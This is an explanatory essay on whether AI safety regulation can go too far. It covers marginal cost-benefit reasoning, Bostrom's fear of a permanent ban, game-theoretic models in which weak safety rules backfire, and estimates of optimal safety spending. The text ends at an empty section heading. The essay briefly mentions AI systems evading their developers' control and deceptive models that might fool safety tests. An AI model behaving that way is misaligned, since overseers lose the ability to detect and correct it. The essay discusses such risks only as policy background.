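# Can AI safety regulation go too far, and how would anyone know?

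## What would it mean for AI safety regulation to go too far?

AI safety regulation consists of the laws and official orders governments use to try to stop artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It ranges from modest duties, such as publishing a safety plan, to bans on building certain systems. The most heated arguments are about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Any rule for these models has drawbacks. Developers spend money and staff time on compliance, useful products arrive late or never, and the rule occasionally creates a new danger. Regulation goes too far when the drawbacks of its latest additions outweigh the protection they provide. This definition is hard to apply because nobody can count AI catastrophes the way an insurer counts house fires.

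### What governments try to prevent, and how

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's summary, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliability and a possible loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs and human autonomy, are slower and more diffuse. The dispute over excessive safety rules is mostly about malicious use and loss of control.

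California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, listed in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form.

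A threshold of fifty casualties is far below the harm many AI researchers fear. A rule that is far too burdensome as protection against an accident that kills 60 people can be justified as protection against one that kills millions. From here on, "catastrophe" means harm on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control.

A mitigation is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from AI. Of the several kinds governments can choose from, disclosure is the lightest. The California act, as AGORA reproduces it, leaves the decision to release a model with the company, but requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a report with each new model. Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish, and follow, a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the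 state within 15 days, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger.

A testing rule goes further by requiring someone to examine the model for dangerous abilities before release. The philosopher Nick Bostrom points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a safety test has little value unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans because of the result. Licensing builds in that link by withholding permission until the standard is met. Bostrom thinks such a scheme might be better than a flat ban in theory, but he doubts that anyone could write the criteria precisely enough.

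Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models become more capable. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues for it in the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He wants AI companies to halt progress on algorithms until they can secure their research secrets and their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a vastly capable system, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. He was appealing to the companies, but a government could order the same halt.

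Prohibition is the most restrictive form of regulation. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, the MIT professor Tegmark defended a ban on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until scientists agree that developers can build it safely and controllably and the public strongly supports doing so.

This ordering ranks rules by how much they restrict developers, not by how much they improve safety. A well-designed reporting requirement might prevent more harm than a ban that drives the same work to another country.

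### The arithmetic of one more rule

Economists would put the value of a rule this way:

**net benefit = (fall in the probability of catastrophe × loss avoided) − cost**

The cost of a rule is everything people give up because of it, such as earlier access to a medicine, as well as legal fees. If the rule itself makes some disaster more likely, that increase is subtracted from the fall in the probability of disaster, and the result can be negative.

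To compare lives with money, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their own risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. In an invented example, 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. At that value, an incident that kills 50 people is a loss of $500 million, and a rule that cuts its probability by one percentage point is worth $5 million. For an event that kills a million people, the same cut is worth $100 billion, or 20,000 times as much. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a rule and still reach opposite conclusions because they have different disasters in mind. The amount people pay to avoid small personal risks may also be a poor guide to the value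 of avoiding the end of humanity.

Whether regulation has gone too far depends on its last step rather than on regulation as a whole. The marginal value of a step is its benefit minus its cost. In an invented example, a government adopts four rules one after another, and each percentage point of risk removed is worth 10 units.

| Rule | Cut in risk (percentage points) | Benefit | Cost | Marginal value | Running total |
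|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | 1 | +7 | +7 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 | −2 | +7 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 4 | −3.8 | +3.2 |

The running total of benefit minus cost peaks at +9 after rule 2. That amount of regulation is the optimum. Rules 3 and 4 are overshoot, which means they go beyond the optimum and add more cost than benefit.

Yet the package as a whole still has a net benefit of 3.2 units, so the four rules together do more good than harm even though they go too far. Repealing all of them would lose that benefit, while repealing only rules 3 and 4 would increase it by 5.8 units.

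Which rules are worth keeping also depends on how much a percentage point is worth. Rule 1 is worth keeping if a point is worth more than 1.25 units. The threshold is 30 units for rule 3 and 200 for rule 4. Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be four times as bad as the table assumes should therefore keep rule 3, and someone who thinks it would be thirty times as bad should keep all four. Real rules are harder to assess because they interact. Testers might learn from incident reports what to look for, for example, so the value of each rule would depend on which others are in place.

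### Complaints that sound alike

People who say that AI regulation has "gone too far" can mean quite different things, and the remedies differ too.

Some critics who say AI safety regulation goes too far mean it literally. They accept that a rule works and is reasonably well drafted, but they don't think the extra safety is worth the sacrifices it requires. Their remedy is to repeal the rule or loosen it.

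Others mean that the rule has the wrong target. Bostrom describes one example, "safety theater", in which a badly designed regulation adds bureaucracy and slows useful applications without reducing the real risks. The fall in probability in the formula is then about zero, so the rule does net harm however small its burden. Dropping it helps, but its failure doesn't show that people have enough protection. They may have too little, because the real danger remains.

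A third group objects to how regulation is executed. In June 2026, Liron Shapira, who wants governments to pause AI, welcomed the US government's ban on Anthropic's model Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, he praised the precedent but called the rationale "boneheaded". He was not asking for less protection. A badly executed rule can also look like one that goes too far. If better drafting cut the cost of rule 3 from 3 units to 0.5, the rule's marginal value would rise from −2 to +0.5, and there would be no case for repealing it.

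Governments can also make opposite mistakes at once. Rob Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, expects society to take dramatic actions that help little while failing to take simple ones that would help a lot. *Bostrom Goes Unheard* (Mowshowitz, 2023) quotes him objecting to talk of over- and under-reaction because there is no single dial that society turns up or down. For example, a government that adopted only rules 3 and 4 would spend 7 units to gain 1.2 and forgo the 9 units from rules 1 and 2. It would be both over-regulating and under-regulating, so telling its legislators to regulate less would be as unhelpful as telling them to regulate more.

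### A worry from inside the safety camp

Some people who think AI is dangerous also worry about overshoot, and Bostrom is the best known of them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make AI risk a serious subject, and in 2023 he still directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. On 10 November that year, the British online magazine UnHerd (2023) published an interview in which he said he worried about too much fear of AI.

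In UnHerd's edited text, Bostrom said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, and that he had "started slightly worrying" that the growing attention to risk might overshoot. He feared a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatised that a more or less permanent ban follows. He thought this unlikely, though less so than a year before. He also said that people were still not worried enough, and he wanted society's concern to rise slightly, to what he considered the best level, and stop there.

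This is not a contradiction, because in the table's terms Bostrom placed society a little short of the optimum, where one more step of concern still had positive marginal value. He was worried about the momentum. In the fuller transcript that Mowshowitz reproduces, Bostrom extrapolated the past year's change in public and official attitudes and concluded that a few more such years would end in something like a permanent ban. He compared public alarm to a wrecking ball that nobody can steer precisely.

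Bostrom also had a reason to think that never building superintelligence would hurt humanity's chances of survival. Other technologies, such as advanced synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology, might also wipe humanity out. If they arrive before superintelligence, people have to survive each of them and then AI as well. If AI comes first and goes well, it could help with the others. He conceded that the matter is more complicated, because people need time to prepare for AI.

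The press treated Nick Bostrom's interview as a confession. The Daily Beast ran the headline *Nick Bostrom and AI Doomers Admit They're Going Too Far*, although the article itself reported his view that concern was still too low. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely and considers the danger high, went through the transcript line by line. He called the most widely shared account of the interview, that Bostrom regretted his focus on AI risk, "highly misleading", and estimated that the first 80% of the conversation was about existential risk. He did find one answer odd. Asked whether he regretted his focus on risk, Bostrom said yes, explaining that the long neglect of the subject was over and there was now less need to add to the concern. Mowshowitz could not see why that called for regret, since if concern was still below its best level in late 2023, raising it had been right all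 along.

Mowshowitz accepts that it would be tragic never to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. He put the chance of never building it above 1%, and below 10% if AGI is not too hard to build and civilisation lasts a few more decades. He also wrote that in most futures where humanity survives, he will at some point be saying that many AI rules went too far. He quotes similar remarks by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, who called the risk of overshooting real but far smaller than the risk of undershooting. In 2022 Bensinger had written that the institute's leaders would regard humanity never building AGI as the worst catastrophe in history.

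They disagree partly about how easily governments could stop AI, which Mowshowitz and Bensinger think would be extremely hard, and partly about the odds of disaster if development continues. They also disagree about whether a mistake in the cautious direction would last. Bostrom imagined surveillance, propaganda and censorship making an anti-AI orthodoxy permanent, whereas Mowshowitz doubts that societies stay locked in like that. This last disagreement probably matters most. A ban that is eventually lifted would delay AI's benefits, but a permanent one would forfeit everything AI might ever have brought, so even a small chance of permanence deserves attention. Nobody has good evidence either way about whether a ban on a general-purpose technology could be permanent.

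Bostrom's 2026 paper models how long people alive today should want to wait for superintelligence, and recommends moving quickly towards AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He again warns that a pause could become permanent, and now explains how. A body with the power to delay superintelligence could postpone it at each new deadline, like someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water every time. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, so he sees the danger chiefly where one dominant actor or an international body controls the timing. There is little risk of this when a company uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because its pause ends when a rival catches up.

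Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician in the safety camp, counts Bostrom among the strongest influences on his thinking, but in *Full speed ahead* he called the paper's position accelerationism and, in present circumstances, abhorrent. The label fits the first half of Bostrom's advice better than the second, which is to slow down by pausing before deployment.

An economic version of the permafrost argument had also appeared by late 2026. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepts that AI carries an existential risk but argues that progress depends on a self-reinforcing cycle of investment, which a pause would stop and investors might not restart for a long time. Like Bostrom's fear, this is a case against pacing and prohibition, and it has little bearing on a duty to publish a safety plan or report an incident. Such a duty can still be overshoot if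 its burdens outweigh its benefits, even when it poses no danger of halting AI permanently.

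## Can policymakers know the right direction without knowing the right amount?

Nobody can calculate the optimal amount of AI regulation with any confidence, because nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much a given rule would reduce that chance. *When You Don't Know the Optimal Answer*, an essay on the Substack newsletter The Limestack, argues that policymakers only need to know whether the next step should be towards more regulation or less.

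The essay begins with an art collector deciding whether to pay $5 million for a painting. The painting's value is hard to estimate without knowing the artist, the condition or the resale market, but the collector only needs to know whether it is worth more than the price. If the seller is out of touch and asking too little, the collector should buy, whether the painting is worth $6 million or $100 million. If it looks like a forgery, the collector should walk away. Traders often reason this way because they rarely have time for a full valuation. A trader who learns of a company scandal before the market does can sell the shares without knowing how far they will fall.

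The writer then turns to AI, expecting superhuman systems within a decade and a real chance that they will wipe out humanity. The writer can't say how much society should give up to reduce that chance, and uses two imaginary buttons to illustrate the difficulty. The first creates superintelligence immediately, with a 95% chance of utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The second delays superintelligence by ten years, and the extra safety research cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 1%. The writer doesn't know whether anyone should press either button, or how the answer for the first would change if the risk were 10%, 30% or 80%. The writer still concludes that policymakers should value AI safety more than they do, because most politicians hardly take the risk seriously and some improvements would require little sacrifice, such as published safety protocols and legal protection for whistleblowers.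 If government ever does too much, the writer will gladly change position.

This reasoning depends on four conditions. Regulation has to run along one scale, from less to more. Net benefit has to have a single peak on that scale, so that any step that increases it leads towards the optimum. The steps have to be small and reversible, so that a mistake does little harm. People also have to agree on whether the next step does more good than harm. Some measures meet all four conditions fairly well, but AI regulation as a whole does not.

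### Agreeing on the next step

Pressing the second button is a single step that would lower the risk by four percentage points in return for ten years' delay, and the writer can't say whether to take it. So asking only about the next step doesn't always avoid the difficulty of valuing safety. A policymaker also has to estimate both what a rule is worth and what must be given up for it, whereas the collector learns the price from the seller.

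Rough estimates can still settle some cases. For the four invented rules in the table above, suppose legislators know only that removing a percentage point of risk is worth somewhere between 10 and 100 units. Rules 1 and 2 are worthwhile at any value in that range, so legislators should adopt both. Rule 4 is worthwhile at none of them, so they should reject it. Rule 3 is worthwhile only above 30, so they can't tell whether to adopt it. Numerical models of the optimum are attempts to narrow that range.

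Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on AI and law, call an international treaty against frontier AI development a bad idea in *Radical Optionality* (2026). But they favour measures that give governments better information about AI while placing little burden on developers. Many supporters of such a treaty would favour those measures too. The two camps agree that the less burdensome measures would do more good than harm, but disagree about whether the more burdensome ones would.

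The essay's argument therefore supports particular measures whose cost is small next to almost any plausible benefit, but not the broader conclusion "Value AI safety more." The list of such measures changes as governments adopt them. Winter and Bullock note that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk. Legislators in those states now have to weigh the cost of the next measure against its plausible benefits.

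### When a weak rule lowers safety

Policymakers can find the best level of regulation by making small changes and keeping those that improve outcomes, unless they would have to pass through worse levels to reach the best one. In that case, they will stop at a level that is better than those near it but not the best. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) describes a market in which a little more AI regulation makes outcomes worse, but a lot more makes them better than they were at the start.

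Their model is a game between two companies. A general-purpose developer builds an AI model, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. Each can spend money on the product's performance and on its safety. First, a regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the developer chooses how much performance and safety to build in. Finally, the specialist either adds more or drops out. If it drops out, neither company earns anything.

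In the simplest version safety is the only choice, and a safer product earns more. With revenue equal to the final level of safety and an even split between the companies, their profits are:

**developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the developer adds)²**

**specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (safety the specialist adds)²**

Because of the squared terms, each additional unit of safety costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, where a little more safety would cost as much as it earned. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company makes a profit of about 0.188.

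Now suppose the regulator forbids the specialist to sell anything with a safety level below 0.49. The product already exceeds that level, but the rule gives the developer a reason to stop spending on safety. Without the rule, if the developer added no safety, the specialist would raise the product only to 0.25, and the developer would earn 0.125. With the rule, the specialist has to raise it to 0.49 or leave the market, and it stays because it can still make a tiny profit. The developer then collects half the revenue, 0.245, without spending anything, and the product is slightly less safe than it was before the rule.

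Other minimums produce different results. These figures follow from the paper's formulas, with the revenue split held even throughout:

| Minimum for developer | Minimum for specialist | Safety the developer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
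| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Raising the specialist's minimum has no effect until it passes 0.375. Safety then drops by a quarter, because the developer now does better by adding nothing. Raising the minimum further increases safety again, but safety exceeds the unregulated level only when the minimum is above 0.5.

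A legislature that set the minimum at 0.4 would see safety fall. If it judged by that result alone, it would repeal the rule, and safety would return to 0.5. A minimum of 0.6 would have made the product safer than either choice, but it would have eliminated the specialist's profit. With minimums for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation.

Companies can gain from a rule that forces them to spend more. In the unregulated game, both would be better off if each added 0.5. But once the developer has done so, the specialist makes more money by adding only 0.25, and the developer knows this in advance. A rule that binds both companies assures the developer that the specialist will do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this might be why some companies ask for regulation.

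The result holds for more than one set of numbers. In the safety-only game with costs of this form, Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum for the specialist backfires whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue, and that setting minimums for both companies slightly above their unregulated levels always leaves both better off. When they added performance as a second choice and solved 49,686 versions of the game by computer, backfiring again appeared where the rule was weak and fell mainly on the specialist. In a separate example with three specialists, a minimum for specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three markets, and adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

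Whether weak rules backfire depends on how the market works, though. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that sells access to several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Accidents cost the agencies money, and safety training makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. In this model, a minimum safety level increases spending on safety whether it applies to the developer or to its customers, and weak rules don't backfire. Tsoy attributes the difference from the earlier paper's result to that paper's simplified costs and its lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining. Strict rules still reduce profits in the newer model, and might slow AI adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

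Neither model applies well to catastrophic risks, which Tsoy explicitly sets aside. In the simple game above, the developer spends on safety because safety brings in revenue, but most victims of a catastrophe would be people who had never bought the product. A weak rule can backfire only if the developer would have spent something on safety without it, since spending can't fall below zero. California's act also applies to frontier developers rather than to specialists alone, so it isn't the kind of rule that backfires in the model.

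Still, a single counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that governments should do less whenever a step has negative marginal value. Sometimes they should do less, but sometimes the better response is to make the standard stricter or apply it to a company that the first version left out. Legislators need to know why the step failed before they can tell which response is better.

### Too much and too little at once

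The essay treats safety as one quantity that policymakers can value more or less. Rob Miles's objection that society has no single dial applies here too. *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (Barnett, 2023) discusses the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998 with strong bipartisan support. The act made it illegal to break the digital locks on copyrighted works, even to make otherwise lawful copies. Critics say this discouraged cryptography research around the world and made computer systems less secure, while having only a minor effect on piracy. If they are right, the same provision restricted researchers too much and protected copyright holders too little, so a campaign for simply "more" or "less" copyright protection would have missed the problem.

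AI policy could go wrong in the same way. In *Locked Down*, Leicht warns that policy driven by national security may put frontier AI in the hands of intelligence agencies or unpredictable political appointees, and that this concentration of power could entrench itself. But Leicht also regards the security risks as real, and proposes dividing authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between government and outside bodies. Under the arrangement Leicht fears, the state would have too much control over the models and outsiders would have too little power to check the state. People on both sides of an argument about that arrangement could claim to want more safety.

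Some gains in safety do not come at the expense of innovation. Winter and Bullock point out that someone can object to excessive rules for nuclear power stations without wanting private citizens to buy warheads. They think governments can prepare for dangerous AI by hiring experts, gathering information and creating flexible legal powers, without slowing developers much. A government that does all this but imposes few restrictions has no obvious place on a single line from "less regulation" to "more regulation".

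The simplest fix is to apply marginal reasoning to one measure at a time. This works for measures that barely interact, but it works badly for those that do, such as the minimums for the developer and the specialist. In the even-split example, setting a minimum of 0.4 for only the specialist does harm. Adding a minimum of 0.25 for the developer removes that harm, even though it only requires what the developer would have done anyway.

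### Steps that are hard to take back

Winter and Bullock write that regulatory regimes are "stickier and more path-dependent than you might expect", so a government that commits itself to one approach may find it hard to change course. They cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to regulate home taping shortly before personal computers made most of the law irrelevant. Congress's ban on breaking digital locks is still in force 28 years after it passed.

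Waiting can also be hard to reverse. A regulator needs years to recruit scarce specialists and set up secure testing. A government that waits until the danger is unmistakable may have to choose between doing nothing and doing something crude. A company that publishes the weights of a dangerous model can't recall the copies.

So each side can say that its choice is the reversible one. Supporters of a pause point out that humanity can always build superintelligence later but can't come back from extinction. Bostrom answers that a pause could renew itself indefinitely. Both arguments concern large steps, and the painting is a poor guide to those. A duty to report incidents fits the essay's assumptions much better, because legislators can repeal it without having lost much in the meantime, even if repeal takes longer than they would like.

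### Will society overreact without any help?

The essay compares how much policymakers care about AI safety now with how much they should. Barnett's post of 1 November 2023 instead draws attention to how much they will care compared with how much they should.

Barnett argued that many stories about AI disaster assume society will fail to react to the danger. In one he quotes, an AI-designed virus kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. He found this implausible because governments and the public were already reacting while AI was nearly harmless and had little economic effect. In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, Britain held an international safety summit, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. Barnett expected regulation to become stricter and broader as AI grew more powerful, because AI would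 improve visibly over years, people often think ahead and listen to experts, and almost everyone already agrees that AI shouldn't kill everybody.

A well-known member of the AI safety community had told Barnett that governments would never require tests that deceptive AI systems couldn't fool. Barnett forecast a 60–90% chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Testers might place a model in a simulated world or examine its internal workings for hidden motives. Barnett didn't claim that such tests would catch everything.

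He concluded that if strong regulation is coming anyway, advocates should focus on making it good. He worried more about hasty rules based on a poor understanding of the risk than about public indifference, and he preferred careful, expert-led policy work to broad public campaigns.

This creates a difficulty for the essay, because a push in the right direction today may add to an excess later. Suppose regulation does run along one scale, with its level at 3 today and the optimum at 6, and the level will rise steadily to 8 over ten years whatever advocates do. A campaign that adds one point throughout brings regulation closer to the optimum for the first five years and takes it further away for the next five. Whether the campaign is worthwhile depends on when the danger is greatest and on whether the extra point lasts, since a campaign that only gets the same laws passed sooner does no harm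 later.

The weak point in Barnett's argument is the word "default". Ulrik Horn, commenting on the post, suspected that governments were moving partly because groups worried about AI risk had spent years working on the subject. In another discussion of the post, Barnett explained that he was describing a trajectory, and that policy would tighten as AI came to matter more in people's lives. A critic answered that those groups deserved much of the credit for the recent push and that the trend might not continue without them. Barnett's forecast couldn't show whether it would, the critic added, because it concerned a world where advocates are hard at work. China offers a partial comparison. It introduced rules for recommendation algorithms and generative AI even though campaigners against extinction risk had much less influence there, which suggests that governments will regulate AI for their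 own reasons, though these may differ from the campaigners' reasons.

Events since 2023 haven't decided the question. Biden's order, one of Barnett's clearest signs that society was responding, lasted less than fifteen months before President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Pressure for regulation later returned. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that employees of the leading companies were asking Washington to help build a plan for slowing AI down. In November, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported in a headline that the US midterm elections had favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. The long-run direction fits Barnett's prediction, but the revocation shows that the level of regulation can fall as well as rise. And an appeal by 1,200 AI workers can hardly be said to have happened without advocates.

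How much this should worry advocates depends on how soon they expect superhuman AI and how hard they think it will be to control, as a commenter called JWS pointed out in reply to Barnett. If it is close and very hard to control, a few clumsy laws matter little compared with the coming disaster, but laws that backfire may be the greater danger if it is further away and fairly easy to control.

### Why cheap measures survive the objection

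Even someone who expects society to overreact has reason to support inexpensive measures now, because governments that understand AI poorly are more likely to overreact badly. Winter and Bullock argue that a state without the capacity to regulate competently may impose harsh and clumsy rules once people realise how much AI is about to change. Incident reports, whistleblower protection and in-house expertise would help such a government see which restrictions it doesn't need. These measures could reduce the risk of both overregulation and catastrophe. They would also help collect the evidence needed for regulation based on the best available evidence, as Barnett wanted.

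Winter and Bullock would have governments spend almost unlimited money on preparation. Even if a programme had a 95% chance of being wasted, they write, the remaining 5% chance of improving the arrival of transformative AI would justify the expense many times over. Reasoning like this can justify nearly anything. It depends on the programme bringing a large benefit if it succeeds and doing no damage if it fails. They guard against the worst abuse by treating harm to innovation separately and insisting that it stay negligible. But the public money is still a cost, and someone has to check that the burden on developers is as light as they promise.

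A light rule isn't necessarily a good one either. The specialist's minimum of 0.4 was a weak standard that the unregulated product already met, yet it reduced safety by a fifth. Before passing a light rule, legislators should ask who might take it as a reason to do less. A safety standard that covers only one company in a supply chain may have that effect on the company next to it, though it is hard to think of anyone who would do less because of incident reporting.

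### A promise to change sides

The essay's writer promises to change sides if they come to believe that government is doing too much about existential risk. The promise is fine as a statement of good faith, and it is more than many campaigners offer. But it is close to useless as a safeguard, because it depends on what the writer believes and nobody else can tell when that condition has been met. An advocate could sincerely keep the promise for twenty years while regulation went far beyond the optimum, because they never came to believe that it had.

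People who prefer to wait often make the reverse promise. Winter and Bullock want governments to be ready to regulate "when and if it becomes clear that regulation is needed". Legislators can keep calling the need unclear if they dislike regulation, or the excess unproven if they like it. Winter and Bullock's plan at least includes collecting the information that both sides would have to argue about.

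A usable commitment names something that both sides could observe. For example, an advocate might say that a reporting duty should be repealed if three years of incident reports change no company's practices and no regulator's decisions. The condition may be badly chosen, and new evidence may justify revising it, but others can see the revision and ask for an explanation. Legislators can write such conditions into law as triggers and sunset clauses.

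Barnett's forecast has some of this quality, since it gives a date and lists the tests that would count, and he posted it as a question on the prediction site Manifold. In a comment on his post, he added that whether today's rules are strict enough to prevent future harm matters less than whether governments have the tools to adjust them as they learn what AI can do and how hard it is to control.

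## How much cost or delay is a lower risk of catastrophe worth?

The legislators in the four-rule example had only a wide range for the value of reducing risk by one percentage point. Several economists and philosophers have tried to replace a range like that with a figure. Some calculate how much a country should spend on safety while AI development continues, and others calculate how long it should delay AI. Spending on safety reduces ordinary consumption, while a delay means people go without whatever AI would have given them in the meantime, which for some may be a cure for their illness.

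### Paying for safety

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) begins by comparing AI risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit deaths from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that high. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but the comparison makes spending large sums to reduce AI risk seem less strange.

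US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). But it would be foolish to spend that much if the money bought little safety, so Jones's model includes a measure of what the money achieves. A typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person cares only about their own life. The best division satisfies

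**safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk of extinction × value of life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side comes to 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on safety. Jones considers these inputs cautious.

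In the full model, each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The baseline risk of extinction is 1%. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 per American per year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. With a starting risk of 0.5% the best share is 8.3%, and with 2% it is 23.2%. Making safety spending more effective can raise or lower the best share. It would fall to 7.2% if a year's GDP removed only a fifth of the removable risk, because the money would achieve so little, and to 12.5% if it removed four fifths, because people wouldn't need to spend as much.

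The best amount to spend on reducing the risk is sometimes zero. By Jones's rough formula, the first dollar spent in the baseline case returns about three dollars of benefit. If the starting risk were 0.1%, or the money were five times less effective, it would return less than a dollar. Jones drew ten million combinations of inputs at random, with starting risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the draws. A government has to pick one figure before it knows which inputs are right, and the best single figure may differ from the average.

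Nobody has ever spent a sizable share of GDP on AI safety, so the effectiveness figures are guesses. The baseline budget, about $4.4 trillion a year for the United States, is also not tied to specific purchases. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley start with specific measures, including prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years, including up to $10 billion for AI.

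They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century (10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war), they put the combined risk at 17%, or about 1.85% per decade. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next ten years, roughly ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

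Shulman and Thornley think the package would cut the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. The benefit might come only at the end of the decade, so they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion. That is more than the package costs, and it would still be more if the government counted only the roughly 80% of the benefit that goes to Americans alive today. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley find more reasonable, the benefit is over 20 times the cost.

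The result depends mostly on the estimated 0.1-point cut in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like this one and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That may well be right, but it is an intuition expressed as a number. The package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 points, and break-even analysis uses that threshold as a test.

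The package costs about 0.14% of US GDP a year, less than a hundredth of Jones's baseline budget. The two results are compatible, because Shulman and Thornley show only that one package is worth its cost, whereas Jones looks for the point where more spending stops being worthwhile. But they disagree about how much spending reduces risk. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, $400 billion would cut the risk of extinction by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from their package (which also covers nuclear war and pandemics). If spending were twenty times as effective as Jones assumes, his formula would put the best budget at roughly 3% of GDP.

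### When future people count

The calculation so far counts only the interests of people alive today. Jones also tries a modest concern for future generations by adding one future population the size of today's. He values each of those future lives at twice the remaining life of an average American, which triples the value that extinction would destroy. The best budget rises less than threefold, from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, because each extra dollar removes less risk and people feel each further sacrifice more.

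Shulman and Thornley warn against going much further. If it would be an overwhelming moral loss for future generations never to exist, then almost any sacrifice is justified for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction. Governments could cut pensions and medical care to fund large salaries for scientists who stay away from risky technologies, or to train people to live in sealed underground colonies and rebuild civilisation after a disaster. No democracy would keep such a policy for long, and Shulman and Thornley call it an overshoot.

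They also think it would add little safety, because many precautions overlap. In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then ends in existential catastrophe, so the overall risk is 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would reduce the overall risk by half a percentage point, but adding the other would reduce it by only another quarter of a point.

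For goods that mostly help future people, such as refuges, Shulman and Thornley would let governments spend as much as citizens are willing to pay. Five dollars a year from each American would come to $1.65 billion a year. This is a sensible rule for a democracy, but it doesn't settle how much governments ethically ought to spend. Someone who thinks future people matter as much as people alive today will reply that voters undervalue them, and that the right amount is more than voters would support.

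### The price of waiting

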